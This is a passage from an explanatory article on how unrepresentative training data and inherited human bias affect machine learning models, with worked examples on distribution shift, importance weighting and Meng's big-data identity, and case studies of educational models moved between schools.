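# Unrepresentative Training Data and Inherited Human Bias in Machine Learning

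## Samples, labels and the meanings of "bias"

Unrepresentative training data and inherited human bias are two ways that training examples can cause a machine learning model to go wrong. Training data is unrepresentative when the people in it differ from the people the model is later used on, in ways that matter for the prediction. For instance, a hospital might use a diagnostic model trained on patients in another country. A model inherits human bias when it reproduces the prejudice of the people who supplied the answers in its examples. This might happen if an employer trained a hiring model on the decisions of managers who turned women away. The two faults often occur together, but they have different causes, and researchers disagree far more about inheritance. Prejudice in the data does not always reach the model, and the model can weaken, strengthen or even reverse it.

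Both faults can affect the fairly simple statistical models that banks, courts and schools use, as well as large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous collections of it.

### Learning from examples

Suppose a school authority wants to predict its pupils' final mathematics exam marks a year ahead, so that it can offer extra teaching to those likely to do badly. It has records of 10,000 pupils who sat the exam in earlier years. Each pupil has a row containing earlier facts, such as attendance, previous test marks and type of school, and the final exam mark. These rows are the training data. The earlier facts are the features, and the exam mark is the label, the answer that the model learns to predict for each example. Supervised learning covers procedures that take labelled examples and return a rule for labelling new cases.

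The rule is a function $f$ with adjustable numbers in it. In the simplest version it is a weighted sum: so many marks for each point in last year's test, so many off for each week of absence. To choose the weights, the procedure needs a measure of how wrong any given set of weights is, which is the loss. A common choice is the squared error, averaged over the $n$ pupils:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (f(x_i) - y_i)^2$$

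Here $x_i$ stands for the features of pupil $i$ and $y_i$ for the label. The procedure adjusts the weights until the loss on the training data is about as small as it can get. With enough data and a flexible enough rule, $f$ gives, for each combination of features, the average label of the training pupils who had that combination. If pupils with 60 in last year's test and 90% attendance averaged 57 in the exam, the model predicts 57. That average covers only the pupils in the records, and the labels are what somebody wrote down, which may not match what the pupils knew.

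A low loss on the training data proves little, since a flexible rule can more or less memorise the rows. So developers usually set aside a random held-out test set (say 2,000 of the 10,000 rows), fit the model on the rest, and then measure its errors on the test set.

The natural measure for a model that predicts exam marks is its average error in marks. Many models instead predict a yes or no, such as pass or fail, and for these the share of correct answers can be misleading. If 90% of pupils pass, a model that predicts a pass for everyone is 90% accurate but identifies none of the pupils who fail. Researchers therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve", written as A′ in some education papers), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Cohen's kappa measures how far two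 examiners, or an examiner and a model, agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Two examiners who agree on 85% of scripts, when chance alone would give 70%, have a kappa of 0.5. The model that predicts a pass for everyone has an AUC of 0.5 and a kappa of 0.

Comparing accuracy between groups needs the same care. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *fairness and machine learning*, discuss a popular extract from the 1994 US census, which researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. A standard model is right for about 85% of people overall, but for 91% of Black people and nearly 93% of women. Hardly anyone in those two groups earned over the cutoff, so "no" was nearly always a safe guess. (The AUC was higher for both groups than for men as well, which Barocas and colleagues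 call atypical. Models more often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.)

### What a held-out test leaves hidden

The target population is the people on whom the authority will use its model. The training data is a representative sample if its make-up matches that of the target population in the respects that matter for the prediction. Handedness presumably doesn't matter, so including too many left-handed pupils would do no harm. But a shortage of pupils from rural schools might do harm if rural pupils have a different mix of features (covariate shift) or if the same features lead to different results in rural schools (relationship shift).

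Even when run correctly, a held-out test cannot detect how far the training data differ from the wider population, because a random split makes the test records resemble the training records. Suppose nine in ten records come from town schools, and the model's average error is 4 marks for town pupils and 12 for rural ones. A random tenth or fifth of those records is also about nine-tenths town, so the test gives an average error of 4.8 marks. The authority then uses the model across a county where half the pupils are rural, and the average error there is 8. Ten times as many records from the same schools would only make the 4.8 estimate more precise. Splitting the test results by type of school would reveal the 12-mark error, provided the developer thinks to do it and there are enough rural pupils to count. If the records contain no rural pupils, the model's error for them cannot be calculated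 from the held-out data.

In the early 1990s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a collection of handwritten digits whose training and test sets came from different populations. Yadav and Bottou's *Cold Case* (2019) recounts that 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training set and 500 high school students wrote the test set. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), an evaluation of 46 classifiers from 26 organisations found the students' digits significantly harder to classify. Some of the gap may have had nothing to do with the writers, because NIST also used different methods to cut the digits out of the two groups' forms. The researchers who later turned the collection into MNIST, for years a standard benchmark in the field, mixed the groups, taking 30,000 digits from each for training and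 5,000 from each for the public test set. Mixing them was sensible for comparing methods with one another, but it removed the only part of the original design that could show what happens when a model meets a group it has never seen.

Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal faulty labels either. Suppose teachers award the exam marks, and give pupils from one ethnic minority 4 marks fewer than their work deserves. A model that fits those labels perfectly will predict 4 marks too few for these pupils. This can happen even without a column for ethnicity, if postcode serves as a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for another. The held-out rows contain the same deduction, so the measured error is zero. The lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) note that models that learn from prejudiced decisions seem to perform well by the standard methods of evaluation.

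The 4 missing marks are an example of label bias, a systematic gap between recorded labels and the truth that differs between groups. Noise, which is error that varies at random from one judgement to the next, is a milder problem. A tired examiner may be harsh on one script and generous on another, but such errors average out over many cases, whereas a deduction that always falls on the same pupils does not.

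### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" has several distinct meanings, and much of the confusion in this field comes from mixing them up.

To a statistician, bias is error in one direction: an estimate is biased if, on average, it comes out above or below the true value. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) traces the idea, tentatively, to the statistician Ronald Fisher. In public debate the word more often refers to unequal treatment of groups. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, describe "bias" as an overloaded word that in popular media has come to mean a model performing unjustifiably differently across race, gender or class. And in ordinary speech bias is often just prejudice, an attitude that a person holds. (Machine learning also has technical senses that imply no blame, such as the constant that a neural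 network adds to a weighted sum.)

Any of these can occur without the others. A model that predicts 5 marks too many for every pupil has a statistical bias, but it treats no group worse than another, and its error doesn't come from anyone's prejudice. A teacher who dislikes immigrant children is prejudiced, but the marks will still be correct if the teacher has to mark a multiple-choice paper from an answer key.

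Unequal treatment can also occur without statistical error, as in a well-known case from employment. Solon Barocas, then a researcher at Princeton, and the lawyer Andrew Selbst described it to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015). A company called Evolv sold employers a tool for estimating which workers would soon leave, and found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so distance from work can track race closely, and Evolv removed it from the tool. Although the predictor was accurate, using it would have counted against some racial groups more than others.

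Mitchell and colleagues take this idea further using crime data. Courts' risk models usually learn from arrests, which are a distorted measure of crime if the police arrest some groups more readily than others. If crime could be measured perfectly, the data would be free of statistical bias, but in their view it would still reflect what they call societal bias, including in how the law defines crime.

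Waters and Honenberger (2025) draw similar distinctions in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*. They define bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context, and sort most AI biases into error biases (the model does not match the world), inequality biases (it handles groups differently) and process biases (its reasoning departs from some ideal, such as the rules of probability). The scheme has no separate class for prejudice. They advise anyone who calls a system biased to specify which standard it violates and whether the violation is undesirable in that setting. This seems like good advice, because an auditor who finds that the exam model's errors average out to zero and a parent who finds that it sends hardly any rural pupils to the advanced class can disagree about whether it is "biased" and both be correct.

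### Who is in the data, and who made the labels

Barocas and Selbst told the Commission that learning by example can go wrong because of who is in the data or who made the labels. An employer's records may contain few members of some group, and what predicts success in that group may differ from what predicts it in the majority. If the few older employees who excel at a job lack the credentials that their many younger colleagues share, a model is unlikely to learn to value what the older employees have. The past assessments may also be prejudiced. If an employer has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those rejections can learn to reject such applicants too. The 2016 slides call the first problem a "skewed set of examples" and the second "setting a bad example".

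The more a label depends on human judgment, the more it matters who produced it. It hardly matters who ran the scoring for a machine-scored exam, but it matters a great deal who made the label when it is a teacher's estimate of what the pupil would have got. Arrest records are somewhere in between, because an arrest is a real event but whether it happens depends partly on a police officer's choice.

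The two problems also overlap. An employer who refuses to hire women will have few women in its records, so prejudice has changed who is in the data without necessarily making any label false. The remaining outcomes are selective labels, meaning they are recorded only for people an earlier decision-maker selected. They can affect a model quite differently from labels assigned by a prejudiced person.

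### "Bias in, bias out"

Programmers have long said "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that a program's results are only as good as its data. The same point about bias became common in American legal scholarship. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (first posted in 2014, published in 2016), Barocas and Selbst examined hiring models under employment discrimination law. They warned that flawed data can let algorithms "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers", usually without any programmer intending it, and that courts would find the resulting discrimination hard to trace and remedy.

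Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, applied the slogan to the tools that courts and police use to estimate the risk of future crime. Mayson argues that all prediction reflects the past. If Black people were arrested more often in the data, an accurate prediction of arrest will show them being arrested more often in future. This argument does not really depend on a prejudiced labeller. A judge who predicts from experience has the same problem, though the judge's predictions reflect the past less clearly. Mayson therefore sees little hope in removing features that correlate with race, and would rather change what the justice system chooses to predict and how it responds to people at risk of offending.

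Other researchers have doubted that the slogan is a reliable guide. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, surveyed the many meanings of the term and concluded that bias in the steps leading to a model may or may not affect the bias of the model itself, sometimes for the better. The economists Rambachan and Roth (2020), in a paper also called *Bias In, Bias Out* but with a question mark after it, treat the phrase as "folk wisdom" in need of testing. When the humans behind the data are biased against a group, there are four results to tell apart:

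- Inheritance: the more biased the humans are against the group, the less the model favours it.
- Reduction: the model shows a smaller bias against the group than the humans did.
- Reversal: the more biased the humans are against the group, the more the model favours it.
- Amplification: the model shows a larger bias than the data it learned from.

More than one of these four terms can apply to the same model. Inheritance and reversal describe how the model changes as the humans become more prejudiced, while reduction and amplification compare the size of its bias with theirs. Suppose teachers take 6 marks off pupils in some group. A model that would take off more if the teachers did has inherited their bias. It has reduced that bias if it takes off 4 marks and amplified it if it takes off 9. Reversal would mean that the model gave those pupils higher marks when the teachers marked them more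 harshly.

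## How a model fitted to one group fails on another

Since fitting minimises the average loss over the training data, each group in the data counts in proportion to its size. If a small group makes up a share $p$ of the training examples, the loss is

$$L(f) = (1-p)\,L_{\text{large}}(f) + p\,L_{\text{small}}(f)$$

where $L_{\text{large}}$ and $L_{\text{small}}$ are the average losses within each group. When $p$ is 0.1, taking one unit off the large group's loss lowers the total by 0.9, while taking one unit off the small group's loss lowers it by only 0.1. This does no damage if the same rule suits both groups. If they need different rules and the model has room for only one, the result will be close to the rule for the large group.

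### One offset for two kinds of school

Suppose the final exam mark always equals the mid-year mark plus 10 in private schools, and the mid-year mark minus 5 in public (state-run) schools. Real marks are never this tidy, but with no noise in the example every error must come from the mix of pupils. Mid-year marks have the same spread in both kinds of school, 90% of the pupils in the training data attend private schools, and the model has no feature for school type. It predicts the mid-year mark plus a fixed offset $c$, so its mean squared error on the training data is

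$$0.9\,(10-c)^2 + 0.1\,(-5-c)^2$$

This is smallest at the weighted average of the two true offsets, $c = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 8.5$. Predictions are then 1.5 marks too low in private schools and 13.5 marks too high in public ones. The mean squared error on the training mix is $0.9 \times 1.5^2 + 0.1 \times 13.5^2 = 20.25$. If the authority then uses the model where 90% of pupils attend public schools, the error rises to $0.1 \times 1.5^2 + 0.9 \times 13.5^2 = 164.25$, about eight times as large. If the authority offers extra teaching to pupils with low predictions, public school pupils will miss out.

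Lowering the offset slightly from 8.5 would help each public pupil nine times as much as it would hurt each private pupil, but there are nine times as many private pupils, so the two effects cancel. If only 1% of the training pupils were public, the error for them would be 14.85 marks. Even with an equal split, both groups would have an error of 7.5 marks. A model that minimised the average absolute error instead of the squared error would have an offset of exactly 10, and the public pupils would have no influence on it until they made up half the data.

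As with the town and rural schools, adding more data of the same kind doesn't help. With a hundred thousand pupils, the offset is still 8.5 and the held-out error is still 20.25. Replacing the fixed offset with a flexible curve doesn't help either, because the training pupils with any given mid-year mark finished, on average, 8.5 marks above it.

### Covariate, relationship and base-rate shift

Let $x$ stand for a pupil's features and $y$ for the label. The distribution of the two together splits into the mix of features and the link from features to label:

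$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Under covariate shift the mix changes and the link does not:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{target}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)$$

Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues) gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban may change how much people smoke, but it doesn't change the risk for a person with given habits.

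Suppose that in every school the final mark equals the mid-year mark up to 60, and each mid-year mark above 60 adds only half a mark. An education authority trains a straight-line model on selective schools, where every pupil has a mid-year mark of at least 60. The line "30 plus half the mid-year mark" fits these pupils perfectly. At another school, a pupil has a mid-year mark of 30. The model predicts a final mark of 45, but the pupil gets 30. The model is wrong even though the relationship between the marks is the same in both schools, because a straight line that fits marks above 60 doesn't fit lower ones.

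Under relationship shift the link itself changes:

$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)$$

The private and public schools are an example of this if the mid-year mark is the only feature. Pupils with 50 at mid-year average 58.5 in the final exam in the training data and 46.5 in the target population. Suppose the authority adds school type as a feature. Among pupils with 50 at mid-year, private pupils average 60 and public pupils average 45 in both populations. Only the shares of private and public pupils differ, so the shift is now covariate shift. The same two populations can therefore show either kind of shift, depending on which features the model has.

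Base-rate shift, which Storkey calls prior probability shift, is a change in how common each label is, while people with a given label keep the same mix of features:

$$P_{\text{train}}(y) \neq P_{\text{target}}(y), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(x \mid y) = P_{\text{target}}(x \mid y)$$

It tends to occur when the thing to be predicted causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose a reading clinic trains a model to detect dyslexia from a certain pattern of spelling mistakes. Half the children at the clinic have dyslexia, and the pattern appears in 80% of them and in 20% of the others. Of the clinic's children with the pattern, then, 80% have dyslexia. In ordinary schools where 10% of children have it, Bayes' rule gives

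$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31$$

The clinic's model would still put the chance at 80%. It would rank children just as well as before, so its AUC would stay the same, and an evaluation that reported only the AUC would not reveal the problem.

The developer can repair this fault fairly easily by putting the new base rate into the formula. If that rate is unknown, the developer can often work it out from data on children without a diagnosis. If 26% of pupils in ordinary schools show the pattern, the share with dyslexia must be 10%, because 80% of 10 plus 20% of 90 is 26. Storkey describes a fuller version, which averages over the possible base rates according to how well each explains the new features. Developers also create base-rate shifts on purpose. When an outcome such as dropping out is rare, they may balance the training data by discarding most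 of the records of pupils who stayed. The model's probabilities then need the same correction.

Relationship shift may well be a bigger problem than covariate shift in records about people, though research has concentrated on covariate shift. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues used census and traffic data to test how models trained on one American state, city or year performed on another. To separate the causes of lost accuracy, they compared the link from features to outcome among cases whose features were common in both populations. They examined 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, and relationship shift accounted for most of the loss in at least 80% of them. They suspect that missing features are the reason. They expect strong relationship shifts to be rarer with images, because a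 picture usually contains nearly everything needed to label it.

One of their cases closely resembles the two kinds of school. A model trained on 20,000 Californians to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 was 10.3 points less accurate in Puerto Rico. The link between people's features and their income differed most among college-educated people in fields such as management, law and education, where Liu and colleagues thought language might affect pay. When they added English proficiency from the census, the drop shrank to 2.1 points. The same feature didn't significantly improve the model's performance in South Dakota, so a developer has to know something about the target population to choose the right feature.

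They also constructed a covariate shift by training mostly on younger Californians and testing mostly on older ones, which lowered performance by 11.2 points. Some of that drop may be due to a difference between the groups. As in the 1994 census data, the group with fewer high earners, here the younger one, is easier to predict, so even the best possible model would probably make more errors on the older group.

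### Importance weighting

The authority wants a low average error in the target population, but it has labels only for the training data. Under covariate shift it can calculate one from the other. Writing $\ell$ for the loss on one pupil,

$$\begin{aligned}
E_{\text{target}}[\ell] &= \sum_{x,y} P_{\text{target}}(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y) \\
&= \sum_{x,y} P_{\text{train}}(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y) \\
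&= E_{\text{train}}[\,w(x)\,\ell\,], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}
\end{aligned}$$

The link $P(y \mid x)$ has no subscript because it is the same in both populations, and the second line multiplies and divides by $P_{\text{train}}(x)$. The weight $w(x)$ is the share of such pupils in the target population divided by their share in the training population. If the developer multiplies each training pupil's loss by this weight, the average loss is as if the pupils had come from the target population. Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed fitting models this way in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000).

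Calculating the weights requires features from the target population but no labels. Estimating the two distributions separately is hard when there are many features, so developers often train a second model to predict which population a pupil belongs to. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. If the second model gives a pupil an 80% chance of belonging to the training population, the weight is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, times a constant that is the same for every pupil.

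Now suppose the authority uses each pupil's school type to set the weights but still keeps it out of the prediction rule. Private pupils get a weight of 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, and public pupils get 0.9/0.1, or 9. The best offset becomes $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times (-5) = -3.5$. The mean squared error in the target population falls from 164.25 to 20.25, the lowest possible with a single offset. But predictions are now 1.5 marks too high for public pupils and 13.5 marks too low for private ones. For any single offset between −5 and 10, the two groups' errors add up to 15 marks, so weighting can only move error from one group to the other.

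| Method | Offset | Error, private | Error, public | Mean squared error, 90% private | Mean squared error, 90% public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 8.5 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 20.25 | 164.25 |
| Square root of the weights | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| Full weights | −3.5 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 164.25 | 20.25 |
| School type as a feature | 10 or −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes Shimodaira's suggestion to make weighting more stable by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. The square-root row uses a power of one half, which happens to share the error equally here.

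Adding school type as a feature removes the error, because the model can then learn a separate offset for each kind of school instead of one for both. If the authority has records of 10,000 pupils, the 1,000 public ones are enough to estimate theirs. If the authority doesn't know the school types, it can base the weights only on mid-year marks. These have the same distribution in both kinds of school, so every weight is 1 and weighting changes nothing.

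Weights can also correct the held-out test when applied to the errors on the held-out cases, as the survey describes. In the example, multiplying the squared errors for private pupils in the test set by one-ninth and those for public pupils by 9 raises the test error from 20.25 to 164.25, the error the authority would actually get when using the model.

### When weighting works and when it is unnecessary

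The derivation assumes that the link from the recorded features to the label is the same in both populations, which nobody can confirm without labels from the target population. It also assumes overlap, meaning that every kind of pupil in the target population has some chance of appearing in the training data. In the selective-school example, no training pupil has a mid-year mark below 60, so calculating the weight for a pupil with a mark of 30 would mean dividing by zero. A lack of overlap also makes it hard to tell what kind of shift has occurred. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of relationship shift is not well defined when some features occur in only one of the populations.

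Even with overlap, a few heavily weighted pupils can dominate the fit. *Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that weighting can reduce bias while greatly increasing variance, meaning that the fitted model would change a lot from one training sample to another. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. With weights of one-ninth for 9,000 pupils and 9 for the other 1,000, this gives about 1,230, so the authority has roughly the precision of 1,230 equally weighted pupils instead of 10,000.

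Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues ran simulations to see when weighting the training cases reduces error. They kept the link between features and outcome the same in both populations and trained on 200 cases at a time. When half or a quarter of the training cases came from the target's own mix of features, the unweighted model made smaller errors. Weighting helped only when none of the cases came from that mix. It didn't help in a test on real data, which used Flemish pupils' records to predict mathematics scores in Wallonia. The typical error was 51.6 points without weights and 52.4 with them, partly because most Flemish pupils received tiny weights and so contributed very little. A model trained on Walloon pupils had an error of 43.4 points, so there was room for improvement. Weighting may have failed to achieve it because the link between features and scores differed between the two regions.

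Under pure covariate shift, a model that can represent the true relationship doesn't need weights. Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) gives a short proof, which goes back to Shimodaira. The true relationship has the lowest expected loss at each value of $x$, so it also has the lowest average loss over any mix of values. Storkey concludes that the benefit of weighting is mainly computational, since it lets a developer use a simple model that is accurate only where it will be needed. If the selective schools had a few pupils with low marks, weighting would tilt the straight line towards them and make it fit the high-scoring majority less well. A curve with a bend at 60 would fit everyone without weights, if there were enough low marks to learn it from.

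An unrepresentative sample does no harm if it differs from the target population only in features the model is given, the model is flexible enough, and the data contain enough pupils of every relevant kind. Whether the sample differs in other ways depends on how people got into it. A school that sends in records only for pupils with mid-year marks above 40 has selected on a feature, and the pupils with 50 in its records are still typical of pupils with 50. Selection on the label is worse. Suppose half the pupils with 50 at mid-year get 60 in the final exam and half get 40, and parents release every record with a 60 but only half of those with a 40. These pupils then average 53.3 in the data, although the true average is 50. Weights that depend only on the mid-year mark cannot correct this, since every pupil with 50 gets the same weight.

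### Why size does not cure selection

It is tempting to think that a large enough data set makes such selection unimportant. Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, showed why it doesn't in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). For a population of $N$ people and data on $n$ of them, the error of the sample average is exactly

$$\bar{y}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{y}_{\text{population}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

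Here $f = n/N$ is the share of the population in the data, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $y$ in the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation across the whole population between $y$ and being in the data. To derive the identity, let $R$ be 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else. The sample average is the mean of $Ry$ divided by the mean of $R$, which is $f$, so its error is the covariance of $R$ and $y$ divided by $f$. The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so the covariance is $\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and dividing by $f$ gives the result. The identity holds regardless of how people got into the data, as long as the recorded values are correct.

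Suppose a region has 200,000 pupils whose final marks have a standard deviation of 15, and the authority has records for half of them. Even a small correlation of 0.05 between having a record and final mark means that pupils in the records average 1.5 marks more than pupils outside them. The sample average is then too high by $0.05 \times 1 \times 15 = 0.75$ marks. The textbook standard error for 100,000 pupils is under 0.05 marks, so the authority would report a very precise figure that is wrong by about 16 standard errors. A simple random sample of 400 pupils has a typical error of $15/\sqrt{400}$, which is also 0.75 marks. If the authority obtained records for 80% of all pupils and the correlation stayed the same, its 160,000 records would be about as accurate as a random sample of 1,600.

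Random sampling works well because it keeps $\rho$ small, typically around $1/\sqrt{N}$, or about 0.002 in this region, whereas self-selection does not. If $\rho$ and $f$ stay fixed while the population grows, the error measured in textbook standard errors grows with $\sqrt{N}$. In Meng's words, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

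Researchers cannot calculate $\rho$ from the data alone, because everyone in the data has $R = 1$. They also need the true average from another source, which official counts later provided for COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey run through Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week. The Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) reported that by the end of May 2021 this survey put the share of adults with at least one dose at 70%, when the true figure was 53%. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses was 14 points too high. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37% in a survey of about 25,000 people and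 14% in a designed survey of 2,700.

Meng's identity applies to the school example because the offset there is an average. Suppose the target population is a county with 90,000 public and 10,000 private pupils, and the training data contain 1,000 of the public pupils and 9,000 of the private ones. The true average offset is −3.5, but the average in the data is 8.5, an error of 12 marks. This error is the product of the correlation between a pupil's offset and being in the data (0.889), $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ (3), and the standard deviation of the offsets (4.5). The authority would on average get closer to the county's true offset by picking one pupil at random than by using all 10,000 records.

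The identity also applies to each of the separate averages that a flexible model estimates. If school type is a feature, pupils of the same type all have the same offset, so $\sigma$ and the error are both zero. But when parents hold back poor results, $\rho$ is above zero even among pupils with identical features, and collecting more records in the same way does not bring it to zero.

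## School data: models moved between kinds of school

Real schools differ in more ways than a fixed number of marks, and a developer can rarely tell in advance whether a model fitted in one school will work in another. Schools move models anyway, often because they have little choice. A small American school district may have too few past pupils to train a model, and *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) notes that such districts may have to borrow data from others. Research offers them limited guidance. *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction* (Fields, Islam and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies of university student retention use data from a single institution. Its own project involved researchers at three universities, but all 720 student records came from one of them. The few studies that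 have tested models moved between schools have found conflicting results.

### Urban, suburban and rural pupils

The clearest failure comes from *Population validity for Educational Data Mining models* (Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues, 2014), which studied middle-school pupils in the north-eastern United States who used ASSISTments, an online program that sets maths problems and offers hints. Classroom observers recorded whether a pupil seemed bored, confused, frustrated or absorbed in the work, while the program logged what the pupil did. The researchers matched the two records and trained a detector for each of the four states to recognise it from the log alone. A working detector could prompt the software to help a confused pupil, or let researchers study boredom in far more pupils than observers could watch.

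They trained separate detectors on urban, suburban and rural pupils. On new pupils from the same population, the detectors averaged a kappa of 0.26 and an AUC of 0.67, modest but clearly better than guessing. On pupils from a different population, the averages were 0.03 and 0.52. If chance alone produced 50% agreement with the observers, a kappa of 0.26 would mean 63% agreement and a kappa of 0.03 would mean 51.5%. The detectors were therefore close to useless on a different population, even though all the pupils used the same software in the same part of one country.

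A change in the base rate of boredom alone can't explain this, because it would have left the AUC unchanged. Either the pupils in the new population did things that were rare in the training logs, or the same actions went with different moods. In the second case, a long pause before an answer might mean careful thought in a quiet classroom but a chat with a neighbour in a noisy one. *Modeling Classroom Discourse* (Samei, Olney and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier work that found urban pupils went off task more often, and made more careless errors, than rural and suburban pupils.

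Ocumpaugh and colleagues also trained detectors on all three populations together. These had a kappa of 0.18 for urban pupils and 0.16 for suburban ones, but only 0.06 for rural ones, so including rural pupils in the training data did very little to help them. The links between actions and moods may differ between the populations, making it hard for a single rule to fit them all. That would also explain why the pooled detectors fell short of the 0.26 that the separate ones averaged.

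It is less certain that the rural setting contributed. Pupils at one school share teachers, computers and a timetable, and may also have had the same observers. Unless each population comes from many schools, a difference between urban and rural pupils may just reflect the particular schools that took part.

### Models that survived the move

Five years later, Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) got nearly the opposite result with the same type of detector in *Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset*. They used the logs of 69,174 students who worked on an online maths platform over a full school year. They grouped the students by typical platform use and by demographic features, then trained detectors on one group and tested them on the others. The detectors did about as well on the other groups as on their own. A detector trained on a single group had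 only a small advantage over one trained on all the students.

Training set size may explain some of the contrast. In simulations, Jensen and colleagues found that training sets smaller than 1,500 produced unstable models, whose results on other groups were hard to interpret. A detector trained on few examples can fail elsewhere simply because it is a poor detector. But this can't fully explain the 2014 result, since those detectors worked on new pupils from their own population. The way the groups were drawn probably matters too. A group defined by behaviour and demographics, out of tens of thousands of students, presumably includes students from many schools, so each detector had learned from a wide variety of classrooms.

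Universities have used models trained at other institutions to predict which students will struggle or leave. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (Gardner, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which Jayaprakash and colleagues (2014) trained a warning system at one liberal arts college and applied it at four partner institutions with different profiles. Its recall, the share of students actually at risk whom it identified, was 85% at the college and between 61% and 84% at the partners, averaging 75%. The drop was meaningful, but the system was still useful in practice. Recall alone is not enough to judge such a system, since one that flags every student has a recall of 100%.

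Gardner and colleagues ran the more thorough test at four American public universities, which they call A to D. Each university trained models to predict whether a first-year student would enrol again the following autumn. Privacy law made it hard to share records, so the universities exchanged only the fitted models. The researchers compared three options at each university: its own model, a single model from one of the others, and the unweighted average of the probabilities predicted by the other three universities' models. The last two options need no past records from the university that uses them.

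| University | Training students | Students who return | Change in AUC, single outside model | Change in AUC, average of three | Standard error of that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 80% | −0.057 to −0.015 | −0.022 | 0.016 |
| B | 1,000 | 57% | −0.041 to +0.004 | +0.025 | 0.062 |
| C | 20,000 | 94% | −0.094 to −0.043 | −0.050 | 0.030 |
| D | 30,000 | 98% | −0.039 to +0.019 | +0.003 | 0.066 |

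The changes are relative to the local model. Three of the twelve single models did significantly worse than the local one: D's model at A, and A's and B's models at C. The average of three models did not differ significantly from the local model anywhere, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that it performs similarly. That conclusion is somewhat generous. At B, which had few students, and at D, where hardly anyone left, the standard errors are so large that the data can't exclude a loss of about 0.1. At C, the estimated loss of 0.05 is just short of significance but would matter in practice.

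Still, the averages avoided the worst outcomes. At A and C, the average was close to the best single model and much better than the worst. Avoiding a bad choice matters a good deal to a university with no records of its own, because it can't know which single model would suit it.

The researchers also checked whether moving a model widened the gaps between groups of students. They divided students into four groups by sex and underrepresented-minority status, then measured the gap between the highest and lowest AUC. The gaps were already large for local models, from 0.12 at C to 0.32 at D, and moving a model did not consistently widen or narrow them. Adding the outside models' predictions as extra features in a new model trained on a university's own data did not significantly raise AUC either.

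Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues trained a model on Flemish pupils to predict the financial literacy of pupils in Wallonia, but its accuracy there is untested. Nobody had administered the financial literacy part of PISA, the OECD's international school tests, in Wallonia, so there are no Walloon scores to compare with the predictions. The model explained about 73% of the variation in scores among Flemish pupils, and that figure applies only to Flanders. Weighting the Flemish pupils to resemble Walloon ones barely changed the predictions, and the researchers took this as a hint that the model was robust enough to use in Wallonia. But the weighted and unweighted predictions would also agree if the link between features and scores differed between the regions and both sets of predictions were wrong in the same way.

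### What separates success from failure

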